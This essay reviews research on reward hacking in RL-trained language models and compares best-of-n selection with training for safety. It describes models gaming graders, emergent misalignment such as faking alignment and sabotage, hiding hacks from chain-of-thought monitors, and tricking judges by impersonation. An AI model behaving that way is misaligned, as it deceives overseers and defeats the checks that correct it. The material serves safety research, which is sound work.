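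The rates themselves are hard to interpret because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the checkpoint more honest in general. The gap between the two copies is better evidence, since both were trained on text about honesty.

A second experiment used preferences with no moral content, such as whether Python code should use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, late checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more than early ones did, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents instead described a disagreement between two authorities that didn't include the grader, the gap changed little over training. This comparison serves as a control, because both gaps should have grown if training had simply made the model more responsive to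 anything in the documents.

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating versions.

These results come from checkpoints without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also come mostly from coding tasks, and a model may reason about graders when a task resembles its training but not in ordinary conversation. But the tendency would be difficult to remove. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what an alignment test rewards will pass it. If it predicts wrong and the developer penalizes it, the easiest thing for it to learn is what this particular grader rewards.

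OpenAI has also reported a rise in *metagaming*, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task. The rise appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI notes that metagaming does no harm by itself, but a model would need it to get around monitoring or safety training.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the same trend. This was a course project on a single model family, so it can't refute the o3 result, but it shows that developers can't assume RLVR will always produce a reward-seeker.

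### The prediction about varied training

How varied the training is may help explain why one run produces reward-seeking and another doesn't. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures during training make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

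As an example with invented numbers, suppose a run makes 1,000 updates, and each multiplies the odds of the rewarded strategy by 1.01. If there is only one environment, all 1,000 updates can reinforce both a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Each becomes about 21,000 times as likely relative to the alternatives, so if the trick was 100 times as common as the habit at the start, it still is at the end.

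If the same updates are divided equally among ten environments, only 100 of them reinforce each environment's own trick, which grows by a factor of 2.7. The general habit still grows by a factor of 21,000 and ends up almost 80 times as common as the trick in each environment.

*Physics of RL* makes a similar argument with a mathematical toy model. In this model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. Each tenfold reduction in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by roughly the same factor.

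These are all predictions. Van der Weij and colleagues checked their framework against real training runs, but a framework can describe how traits spread and still be wrong about the effect of variety. The o3 experiment doesn't test that forecast either, because it followed one run over time and did not compare varied training with narrow training. To test it, researchers would train copies of one model with the same compute on different numbers of environments, then measure reward-seeking in each copy. Also, unlike in the toy models, a general strategy may work well in some real environments and badly in others.

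If the prediction is right, developers face a tradeoff. They usually add variety to training so that skills carry over to new tasks, but that variety would also make the model focus more on graders. Selection avoids this tradeoff because it doesn't change the generator, even when a developer applies many different verifiers to many kinds of query.

### From cheating to other misbehavior

The results for gpt-oss-120b suggest that learning to cheat makes a model attend more to the grader. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that it can also change a model's behaviour much more broadly. They first gave a model synthetic documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

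The model also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. It pretended to share its developers' aims while its reasoning showed otherwise, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage work. When a narrow habit spreads into broadly bad behavior like this, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*. Højmark and colleagues attribute it to the model learning to treat the grader's approval as a different goal from doing the task properly.

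Three changes to training made the model's cheating less likely to spread to other misbehaviour. One was to prevent the model from cheating, and another was to make the safety training more varied. The third was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but the developer has allowed it, so the model is less likely to generalize from cheating to defiance.

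A model trained with inoculation prompting still learns how to cheat. Højmark and colleagues also point to later work in which the technique still led to undesirable generalization.

Other researchers have reproduced the cheating more reliably than its spread to other misbehavior. In 2026, Black and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a similar experiment on programming-contest problems, with two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. All of the models learned to cheat. Some wider misbehavior appeared in tests of whether a model would disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague, but it varied between models and runs. Cheating in training can therefore lead to broad misalignment, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

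A flaw in the tests does less damage when the tests only select outputs than when the model is trained on them. If 1% of a generator's programs cheat and 5% pass honestly, about a sixth of the programs that pass are cheats, and best-of-16 will return one in roughly 10% of queries. This could badly hurt a user, but the developer can quickly fix the tests, and the generator has not learned that cheating is rewarded. After training, fixing the tests doesn't undo what the model has learned.

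### A penalty on written reasoning

Besides the verifier, developers can use a *monitor*, a separate model or program that looks for signs of cheating. Reasoning models often write out their thinking before they answer, which can reveal it. OpenAI found that GPT-4o could catch the stronger o3-mini cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, and that this often worked far better than looking only at its actions and final answers. Developers may then be tempted to lower the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating.

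Google did this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also acting on the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

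| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Cheating appeared to fall by more than half when measured by the language in the reasoning, but to rise by about a quarter when measured by the features of the solutions. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

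The number of hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than the 61% fall in hacking-related terms, so the model may often have kept mentioning its shortcuts but in fewer or blander words. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, although two small runs are not enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a production model. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

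The exponential target from KL-regularized training shows why a monitor loses value when its output enters the reward. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem fall into four groups. The verifier accepts honest solutions and cheats alike, and the monitor cancels the reward of any cheat that the reasoning mentions. If training makes a rewarded output 24 times as likely relative to an unrewarded one, as in the earlier example with β at 0.314, the result is:

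| Attempt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 20% | 82% |
| Cheat mentioned in the reasoning | 9% | 1.5% |
| Cheat not mentioned | 1% | 4.1% |
| Failure | 70% | 12% |

The penalty reduced cheating of both kinds from 10% to under 6%. But the monitor caught nine in ten cheats before training and only about one in four afterwards. The number of cheats it flagged fell by a factor of six while actual cheating fell by less than half, so the developer can no longer rely on the monitor to show how much cheating remains.

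Selection with the same scores has part of this problem too. About 5% of the time, best-of-16 would return a cheat that the reasoning doesn't mention, so the monitor is no longer an independent check on the selected outputs. The monitor still works for checking the generator, because the reasoning mentions nine in ten of the cheats among all sixteen candidates. A developer who reads the discarded candidates can see how often the generator cheats and how.

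*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which trained models have evaded monitors. Some learned cheats too subtle for a judge to notice, and others tricked the judge by impersonating it. A monitor that works well early in training can therefore miss almost every cheat by the end. Leaving flagged outputs out of the training data doesn't solve this, because the model still learns from the cheats the monitor misses.

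Their alternative, GRAFT, keeps the monitor out of the reward. When the monitor flags an output, the training update changes only a small set of added weights, which the developer deletes after training. Training doesn't encourage the model to hide its cheating, since open and silent cheating receive the same reward. In their experiments, deleting the added weights also prevented cheats that the monitor had missed, presumably because the flagged and missed cheats depended on the same weights.

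*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports results for models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a leading model's outputs, some of which contained cheating, without teaching it to cheat. Their monitors were simple, so gradient routing still needs testing against the subtler cheating of larger models.

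Written reasoning can become less useful even if nobody penalizes it. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studies language drift, the odd and sometimes nonsensical language in trained models' reasoning. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the steps, and Koller proves that RLVR allows unlimited drift, while supervised fine-tuning on examples doesn't. In the experiments, drift occurred when models learned reasoning tasks that the starting model couldn't do. Koller also proves that limiting drift limits the expected reward, so a developer may have to give up some performance to keep the reasoning readable.

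### When reinforcement learning changes little

There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model comparatively gently. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on examples the model had not generated itself. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward was pass or fail, with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

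Reinforcement learning improved the models at the new task and hardly changed their results on unrelated benchmarks. Fine-tuning reached similar results on the new task but damaged the models' other abilities. The damage was worst when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss in other abilities.

Many models can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to where it started. It learns from the model's own outputs, so each update shifts probability among things the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards a style it would never have produced. How much a model forgot of its earlier tasks depended on the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language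 models.

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting only because it moves the model less. In the toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would move the model least, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on outputs from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning itself. These findings are encouraging for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and best-of-n distillation, which train the model on outputs from its own distribution.

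But these benchmarks measured abilities such as general knowledge and programming, and a model can keep all its abilities while becoming less honest. The KL divergence may be small even when this happens. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000, and training raises that to one in 20. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.26 nats by the definition used earlier, and about 0.05 nats in the direction that Shenfeld and colleagues measured, although sabotage has become 500 times as likely. Best-of-16 can produce a much larger KL divergence without making any behaviour more than 16 times as likely.

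Shenfeld and colleagues' finding and Koller's may be compatible. Reinforcement learning can stay close to the starting model if that model already produces good solutions sometimes. If it doesn't, training has to move it further, and drift becomes more likely. A short run that makes a capable model more reliable would then carry less risk than a long run that teaches it something new. Selection also can't easily replace the long run.

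Training can also improve behaviour. OpenAI built realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, and used reinforcement learning to reward traits including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of compute on over 80% of more than 50 independent benchmarks of alignment and good behaviour. This suggests that good traits, like bad ones, can spread beyond the situations in which they are rewarded.

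Best-of-n can't produce that kind of improvement. If a generator tends to flatter users, selection can filter out the flattery wherever a verifier is running, but the generator keeps the tendency. Højmark and colleagues' work is a reason for caution about the OpenAI result, though, because a model that had learned to recognize what alignment tests reward would also score better on them.

### One flawed verifier, used both ways

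The experiments above compare models before and after training, or models trained in different ways. None of them uses the same flawed verifier both to select outputs and to train a model, and then measures behaviour on other tasks. Amini and colleagues used one reward model both ways, but they measured only the quality of the summaries and reviews.

A study comparing selection with training doesn't need a separate experiment for selection with the verifier switched off, because that is just the starting model. If training on flawed tests makes a model cooperate with malicious users when the starting model didn't, selecting outputs with the same tests would have avoided that harm.

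It is uncertain how the two methods compare on new tasks while the verifier is running. A reward model that overrates confident answers might do little damage when used to select programs but a lot when used to select medical advice. Selection could then return worse advice than the trained model gives, because it applies the flawed score directly to every query. A fair study would choose n, the number of outputs sampled per query, so that both methods reached the same score on the original task, then compare them on new tasks with the verifier on and off.

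Agents need to be tested separately because, during a long task, each selected action becomes part of the text that the generator processes before producing the next one. If a flawed verifier selects a cheat at the third step, that cheat is in the generator's context at the fourth, and the generator may continue to cheat even though its weights haven't changed. The effect would end with the task, but some agents now run for days.

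## Whether cost pressure removes the safety advantage of an unchanged generator

Until someone runs that experiment, the safety case for selection rests mostly on argument. Supporters claim that leaving the generator unchanged has four advantages. A developer who switches to training to save money would lose some of these entirely but could partly recover the others.

### Four claimed advantages

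Even if the generator never moves towards the verifier's errors, users see only the selected outputs, and selecting from many candidates also finds ones that the verifier overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. The researchers then optimized against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n with n as high as 60,000. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and could later fall. When the two methods had equal scores from the small model, their scores from the large one were also similar. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak score from the large model. So selection had no clear advantage in the outputs that users see.

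Earlier safety tests still describe an unchanged generator, but they usually measure a single sample, while users get the one a verifier picks from many. A harmful behaviour that appeared once in 10,000 replies could appear once in 625 under best-of-16 if the verifier happens to favour it. Extra sampling can also bring out abilities that a single sample rarely shows. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, warns regulators to take this into account and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to do so. The earlier results are still useful because best-of-n can multiply the rate of any single reply by at most n.

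A developer can also replace a faulty verifier without retraining anything. Lambert describes a case where this would have helped. In April 2025, OpenAI tuned an update of GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter users excessively and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing before release, and withdrew the update within days. If it had used the ratings only to select replies, it could have switched off that score. But the withdrawal also shows that developers can undo training if they keep the old weights. They lose whatever else the update improved, which matters much more after a year of further training on top of the fault than after a week. With selection, they may not have to replace the verifier at all. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) is about reducing reward hacking in best-of-n without changing the reward model.

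The last claim is that the verifier stays an independent check because the generator has had no chance to learn to fool it. As with the monitor in the earlier example, this is true of the generator's ordinary outputs but not of the selected ones, which need some other check. A generator already trained on other unit tests may also have learned tricks that work on new tests.

A generator that was unsafe to begin with stays unsafe wherever its outputs aren't filtered, for example when a customer gets direct access to it or an agent takes a step that nobody scores. Training a model for selection can make this worse. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) points out that such training doesn't penalize the model for n−1 failures as long as one of n attempts succeeds, and that this can justify a model that is less coherent on average but better at its peak. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time,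 someone who uses it without the filter gets a failure four times in five.

### The 2022 debate

Researchers debated several of these points in December 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The discussion began with Buck Shlegeris's post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's evaluations of its outputs. Shlegeris saw no reason to think RLHF was worse than careful prompting or filtering, such as generating 100 outputs and having another model choose the best.

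A commenter called davidad replied that human feedback is systematically wrong, for instance when people prefer an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". A model trained to predict internet text keeps some of the correlations in that text; for example, answers that look well-reasoned tend to be consistent with other information. Davidad argued that reinforcement learning pushes the model to break these correlations, because an answer only has to look well-reasoned to earn the reward. Filtering leaves them intact, so an answer that passes the filter is more likely to have the quality that people thought they were selecting for.

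Shlegeris accepted the first two steps and doubted the others. He couldn't see why KL-regularized training, if it reached its ideal target, would break the correlations more than best-of-n does. But he wasn't satisfied with an argument that relied on the KL penalty. In davidad's view, the penalty only offered a trade-off, since a light one gives little protection and a heavy one stops the model from learning. Another commenter, LawrenceC, answered that selection has the same trade-off, because a developer who demands a very high score runs into the same errors.

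Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built an example in which davidad is right. In it, a model has three modules. Module A makes outputs both truer and more persuasive, B makes them only truer, and C makes them only more persuasive. The model divides a total weight of one among the three. The developer wants truth but can measure only persuasiveness.

Suppose module A contributes to both persuasiveness and truth, B only to truth, and C only to persuasiveness. Their contributions average 3 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C, each with a standard deviation of 3, and the model starts with a third of its weight on each module. The average output scores 3 for persuasiveness and 2 for truth. Best-of-36 selection raises persuasiveness to about 6. Half of that increase comes from unusually high contributions from A, so truth rises too. Training that can only change the weights puts all the weight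 on C, the most persuasive module, and truth falls to zero.

| Method | Persuasiveness | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 | 2 |
| Best-of-36 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Training that only changes the shares | 6 | 0 |
| KL-regularized training that reaches its ideal target | 6 | 3.5 |

The last row expresses Shlegeris's reply numerically. When β is two thirds, the ideal target has the same averages as best-of-36, so the disagreement is about whether a real model can get close to that target.

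Paul Christiano objected that the example assumes its conclusion. The model can't become more persuasive and more truthful at once, because any weight given to C must come from A or B. Selection does better only because it can draw many samples and keep the best. Christiano thought that without a KL penalty the comparison would depend on the details of training, though the two methods seemed quite similar in practice. Marks didn't rely much on the example either. Selection never goes wrong in it, but researchers had already seen best-of-n go wrong with real reward models.

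Like Liu's price theorem, the example assumes that training can only change how often a model uses fixed parts. It shows how training could break a useful correlation that selection would keep, but not how often this happens. If A had been the most persuasive module, training would have put all the weight on A, and truth would have risen with persuasiveness.

Erik Jenner argued that strong enough filtering can also destroy the correlations, so filtering may look safer only because nobody filters hard enough to match a fine-tuned model. In reply, davidad said that some answers are both as useful and as highly rated as possible, so hard selection doesn't have to end badly. Jenner wasn't sure, because the answers that people rate highest might be simple, convincing and false. Jenner did come to think that training was somewhat worse, but became less certain after considering the result about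 KL-regularized training. Even davidad wasn't very optimistic about filtering as a way to make AI safe, and defended it mainly as a way to get near-term help with alignment research.

Shlegeris's narrower final claim seems right. Nobody can say which method does more damage at a given score without knowing how the score relates to what people really want. A follow-up post, *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, favored a third method for the language models of the time, which is to train a model to predict text labelled with human ratings and then prompt it with a high rating. The post found no method clearly better for agents acting in the world.

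### One adversarial sentence in a million

LawrenceC gave an example where the size of the verifier's error matters a great deal. A model can write a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that the verifier mistakenly scores at 100,000. Suppose the model is equally likely to write each of these sentences.

Best-of-16 returns the adversarial sentence only if it is among the sixteen draws, which happens about 0.0016% of the time. Otherwise the selected sentence scores about 94 on average. If the developer instead accepts any sentence that scores above 99, the chance that the accepted sentence is the adversarial one is about 0.01%.

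KL-regularized training can't do anything similar with these scores. The exponential formula gives the following results for three strengths of penalty:

| β | Chance of the adversarial sentence | Average score of the other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 50.1 |
| 7,200 | 52% | 50.1 |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.2 |

If the penalty is strong enough to keep the adversarial sentence rare, the ordinary sentences barely change, and their average score is 50. With a weaker penalty, the model writes the adversarial sentence nearly every time.

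These figures are for the ideal target, but a real run can reinforce the sentence only after generating it. A run as large as R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million outputs, would generate a one-in-a-million sentence about five times. DeepSeek's algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so one extreme score in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of at most 3.9, however extreme the score is. But each reinforcement makes the sentence more likely to appear again, so a weakly regularized run could still converge on it.

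The simplest remedy, which LawrenceC mentions in passing, is to clip the scores. If nothing can score above 100, the adversarial sentence can only tie with the best ordinary ones. A model trained with β at 6 then scores about 94 on average and returns the adversarial sentence 0.0017% of the time, almost exactly matching best-of-16. The example is a good argument against training on unbounded scores from a reward model, but it is a weak argument against RLVR because pass-or-fail tests already limit the score in this way.

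Selection has a more general guarantee than KL-regularized training, whose guarantee holds only for true goals that are close enough to the score. LawrenceC cites a theorem Taylor published in 2015 about *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the highest-scoring fraction of the generator's outputs. If a developer doesn't know what kinds of harm the verifier misses, and wants to be sure that expected harm rises at most sixteenfold whatever they are, the best method is to choose at random from the top sixteenth. Best-of-16 approximates this. The quantilizer's guarantee is most useful to a developer who trusts the generator and doesn't know what is wrong with the verifier. If the generator already does harm in 1 of every 100 replies, a sixteenfold limit still allows harm in up to 16 of every 100.

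### What hard selection costs

A worked example makes Jenner's doubt more serious. Suppose the scores of a generator's outputs follow a normal distribution, and training would raise the typical score by some number of standard deviations. The table shows how many samples it takes on average to find one output that scores at least as high as the trained model's typical output, what those samples cost at the earlier example's price of $0.022 each, and how often a batch of that size would contain an adversarial output that the generator produces once in a million samples.

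| Score above the mean | Samples | Cost per query | Batches with the adversarial output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 6 | $0.14 | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 44 | $0.97 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 741 | $16 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 32,000 | $695 | 3% |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $77,000 | 97% |

At two standard deviations, selection is affordable and hardly ever finds the adversarial output. At four, it costs $695 per query and finds that output about once in 32 queries. Much of the safety of ordinary best-of-n therefore comes from taking few samples, and a developer who does so has to accept lower scores than training might reach. The size of the gap varies by task. Sixteen samples recovered 91% of training's gain on a set of grade-school problems, but 200 weren't enough to match NVIDIA's contest model.

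Accepting lower scores can also reduce safety. Shlegeris argued that RLHF is probably safer than prompting because it gets more performance from a model, so a developer can reach a given level of performance with a less capable one. The same reasoning applies to selection when the developer can't afford enough samples. Suppose a job needs a performance of 60, and a model becomes able to deceive its overseers at an ability of 100. If training brings out 80% of a model's ability, a model with an ability of 75 is enough. If gentle selection brings out only 50%, the developer needs a model with an ability of 120, which would be able to deceive its overseers. This example follows a version of the argument that davidad wrote out and called valid, while doubting several of its premises, including the idea that a single level of performance is enough for a model to turn on its developers.

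### Whether training stays cheaper

The argument is that competition will remove the safety advantage because training is cheaper than selection at high volume, so competitors will choose training.

The break-even results support the first link for a busy service, and researchers give cost as a reason to train. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that several groups have trained models to match best-of-n with a single sample because selection multiplies the cost of every query by n.

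But training doesn't necessarily make queries cheap. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* separates what a reasoning model gains at a fixed reply length from what it gains by writing more. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points at the original length. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, 82% of the total gain. It also made each use cost 30 times as much, which is more than best-of-16 costs. In the earlier coding example, training no longer recovered its cost once replies were about 18 times as long.

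*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) also compares the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. Raising the score on a mathematics contest from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference compute, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap at first because it started from so little compute. If a tenfold increase takes reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pretraining, the total training cost rises by only about 9%, and the increase gives the same gain as tripling the tokens in every reply. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5.

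Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord's estimate relies on a few points from incompletely labelled charts, and that better algorithms have probably improved the returns since. It also argued that high running costs don't last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025. That December, it took GPT-5.2 about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold per year.

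Best-of-16 sampling costs sixteen times as much as a single sample whatever the price, but the difference matters less as prices fall. If prices fall tenfold in a year, best-of-16 costs what 1.6 samples cost the year before. A company whose customers pay well for each correct answer may then see no reason to train the model, whereas a company running a free chatbot with a hundred million queries a day will still see one. Cost pressure is therefore a strong reason to train for high-volume services with short replies and a much weaker one elsewhere.

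### Whether competitors would adopt it

The best-known argument for the second link comes from Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which is about a different choice. Gwern considers a proposal to make AI safe by building only *tool AIs*, which give information and leave the action to people. He argues that *agent AIs*, which learn by reinforcement and act for themselves, will displace tool AIs.

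Gwern concludes that relying on tools is a highly unstable equilibrium, though regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move away from them. This is partly because human approval limits speed. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the whole process, so the owner gains more by removing the person as the machine improves. Gwern also argues that a system will learn better if it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to try next. When YouTube moved from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, a lead researcher called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

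Selection with an unchanged generator, like a tool, gives up some performance for safety, but the economic argument against tools applies only partly to selection. Selection needs no person in the loop and its candidates can run in parallel, so the pressure to abandon it comes more from its cost than from delay. Gwern's argument about intelligence favours search as well as training, because Gwern includes extra computation on hard problems among the things that make a system better. This implies that developers will use both, as most of the strongest contest systems do. However, a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, included in Gwern's reading list, argues that narrow tools will win out economically.

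Shlegeris made a similar point about competition, writing that training on a reward signal "is basically all of machine learning". That matches how developers behave, but the public record doesn't show that cost drives them. OpenAI gave a different reason for dropping the hand-built selection of o1-ioi, and no contest developer has reported giving up selection to save money.

### When inference compute goes into training

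Developers would have a reason to train models even if running them cost nothing, because training can make them more capable. Ord asks whether developers will use their growing inference compute to answer users or to improve the next model, and argues that these two uses have very different effects on safety.

If the compute goes into answering users, new abilities spread slowly. A model that needs a hundred times as much computation per task can do only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. A thief who stole the weights would still have to pay for the computation. The high cost of selection is a commercial disadvantage, but it also limits how widely new abilities can be used. It doesn't stop someone who needs only a few answers, such as instructions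 for a biological weapon, and can pay for a lot of computation on each. Heavy sampling lets such a person get dangerous answers from more models.

A developer that spends its compute on training can put a language model through AlphaGo Zero's cycle of search and training. Ord calculated that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds of this cycle. In October 2025 he knew of no laboratory that had made the full cycle work for language models, and he thought the cycle might stall quickly. A developer that got it to work could greatly improve a model without anyone outside knowing, because the EU's rules require oversight only once a model goes on the market.

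In a cycle where each new model is trained on outputs the verifier chose, the generator stays unchanged for only one round. Any safety tests from before the cycle were run on a model many rounds older than the current one. The safety advantage would disappear even without customers, competitors or a break-even volume to create cost pressure.

### A verifier kept out of training

A developer who trains on one verifier can keep another in reserve. In the 2022 debate, davidad compared this to holding back some historical data when training a financial model. The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* estimates the possible benefit for a hypothetical developer, only 10% of whose training ideas produce an aligned model, one that actually has the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but training can easily teach a misaligned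 model to pass it.

The post argues that if the developer adds the test to the training reward, nearly every model will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned will stay at about 10%. If the developer instead trains without the test, discards any model that fails and tries another idea, a model that passes is aligned 50% of the time. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. This works well until someone advertises a large prize for the translation and people who speak no French look it up.

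Discarding models is expensive. In this example 18% of models pass, so the developer needs 5.6 training runs on average to get one that passes. The chance that a passing model is aligned, 50% in this example, also depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 2% if only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Requiring models to pass a second, equally good independent test would raise it from 50% to 90%.

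A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes that holding a test back is always best. The odds that a model that passes is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how well the test still separates aligned models from misaligned ones. Suppose 10% of models are aligned before the test, and holding it back to screen them raises the share to 50%. If training on the test early, before a model is capable enough to fake its answers, raised the share to 60% instead, the developer would be better off training, even though the test could no longer separate aligned models from misaligned ones. The reply also notes that failures aren't independent, so if several ideas fail, the developer should suspect that the remaining ones are bad too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests using some of the available checks for training and keeping the others only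 for evaluation.

Some developers already do this with written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* says its reinforcement learning does not penalize the model for its reasoning, which helps keep the reasoning informative. But developers can break this separation by mistake, as Google did in its small training run. OpenAI also accidentally let graders see some models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged the evidence moderately strong that OpenAI's accident had not badly damaged monitoring, because a large effect would have shown up in OpenAI's measurements.

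A check can also get worse even when it isn't part of the reward. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against a language-model monitor sometimes weakened a separate probe for deception, and that training against the probe sometimes weakened the monitor. A developer therefore has to keep testing the held-out verifier on known cases of bad behaviour.

### Temporary weights, repeated tests and selective use

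Discarding the trained weights after one problem, as TTT-Discover allows, preserves more of the safety advantage than keeping them. The model everyone else uses never changes, so its safety tests still apply, and a flaw in one problem's evaluator can't affect other uses. The developer still has to check the result with something other than that evaluator, and run the temporary model where it can't do harm. This costs about $500 per problem, which is reasonable for finding a new proof or a faster kernel but too expensive for answering a customer's question.

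For a model that stays in use, the developer can repeat the safety tests after every update. If new tests added $30,000 to the $50,000 training run in the coding example, the break-even volume would rise from 150,000 queries to about 240,000, which a busy service would soon reach. The harder problem is that the tests may miss unsafe behavior. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, and a model that has learned to work out what graders want may pass for that reason alone.

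Developers can also reserve selection for the queries where a mistake would do the most harm. Ord points out that inference compute, unlike pretraining, can vary from task to task, so a developer might use a thousand times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. Suppose the coding company sends the most sensitive 1% of its queries, such as those for code that handles payments or passwords, to the unchanged generator with best-of-16. This generator has never trained on the company's tests. If the trained model handles the rest, the average cost per query rises by 17%, from $0.02 to about $0.023.

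The company then has to maintain two models and recognize the dangerous queries in advance. If a classifier sorts the queries, a harmful request that looks routine will go to the trained model. The arrangement also helps only if the unchanged generator is the safer model. If OpenAI's results from rewarding truthfulness and willingness to accept correction hold up, a carefully trained model could be the better choice for some of the dangerous queries, with best-of-16 and a separate verifier applied to its outputs.
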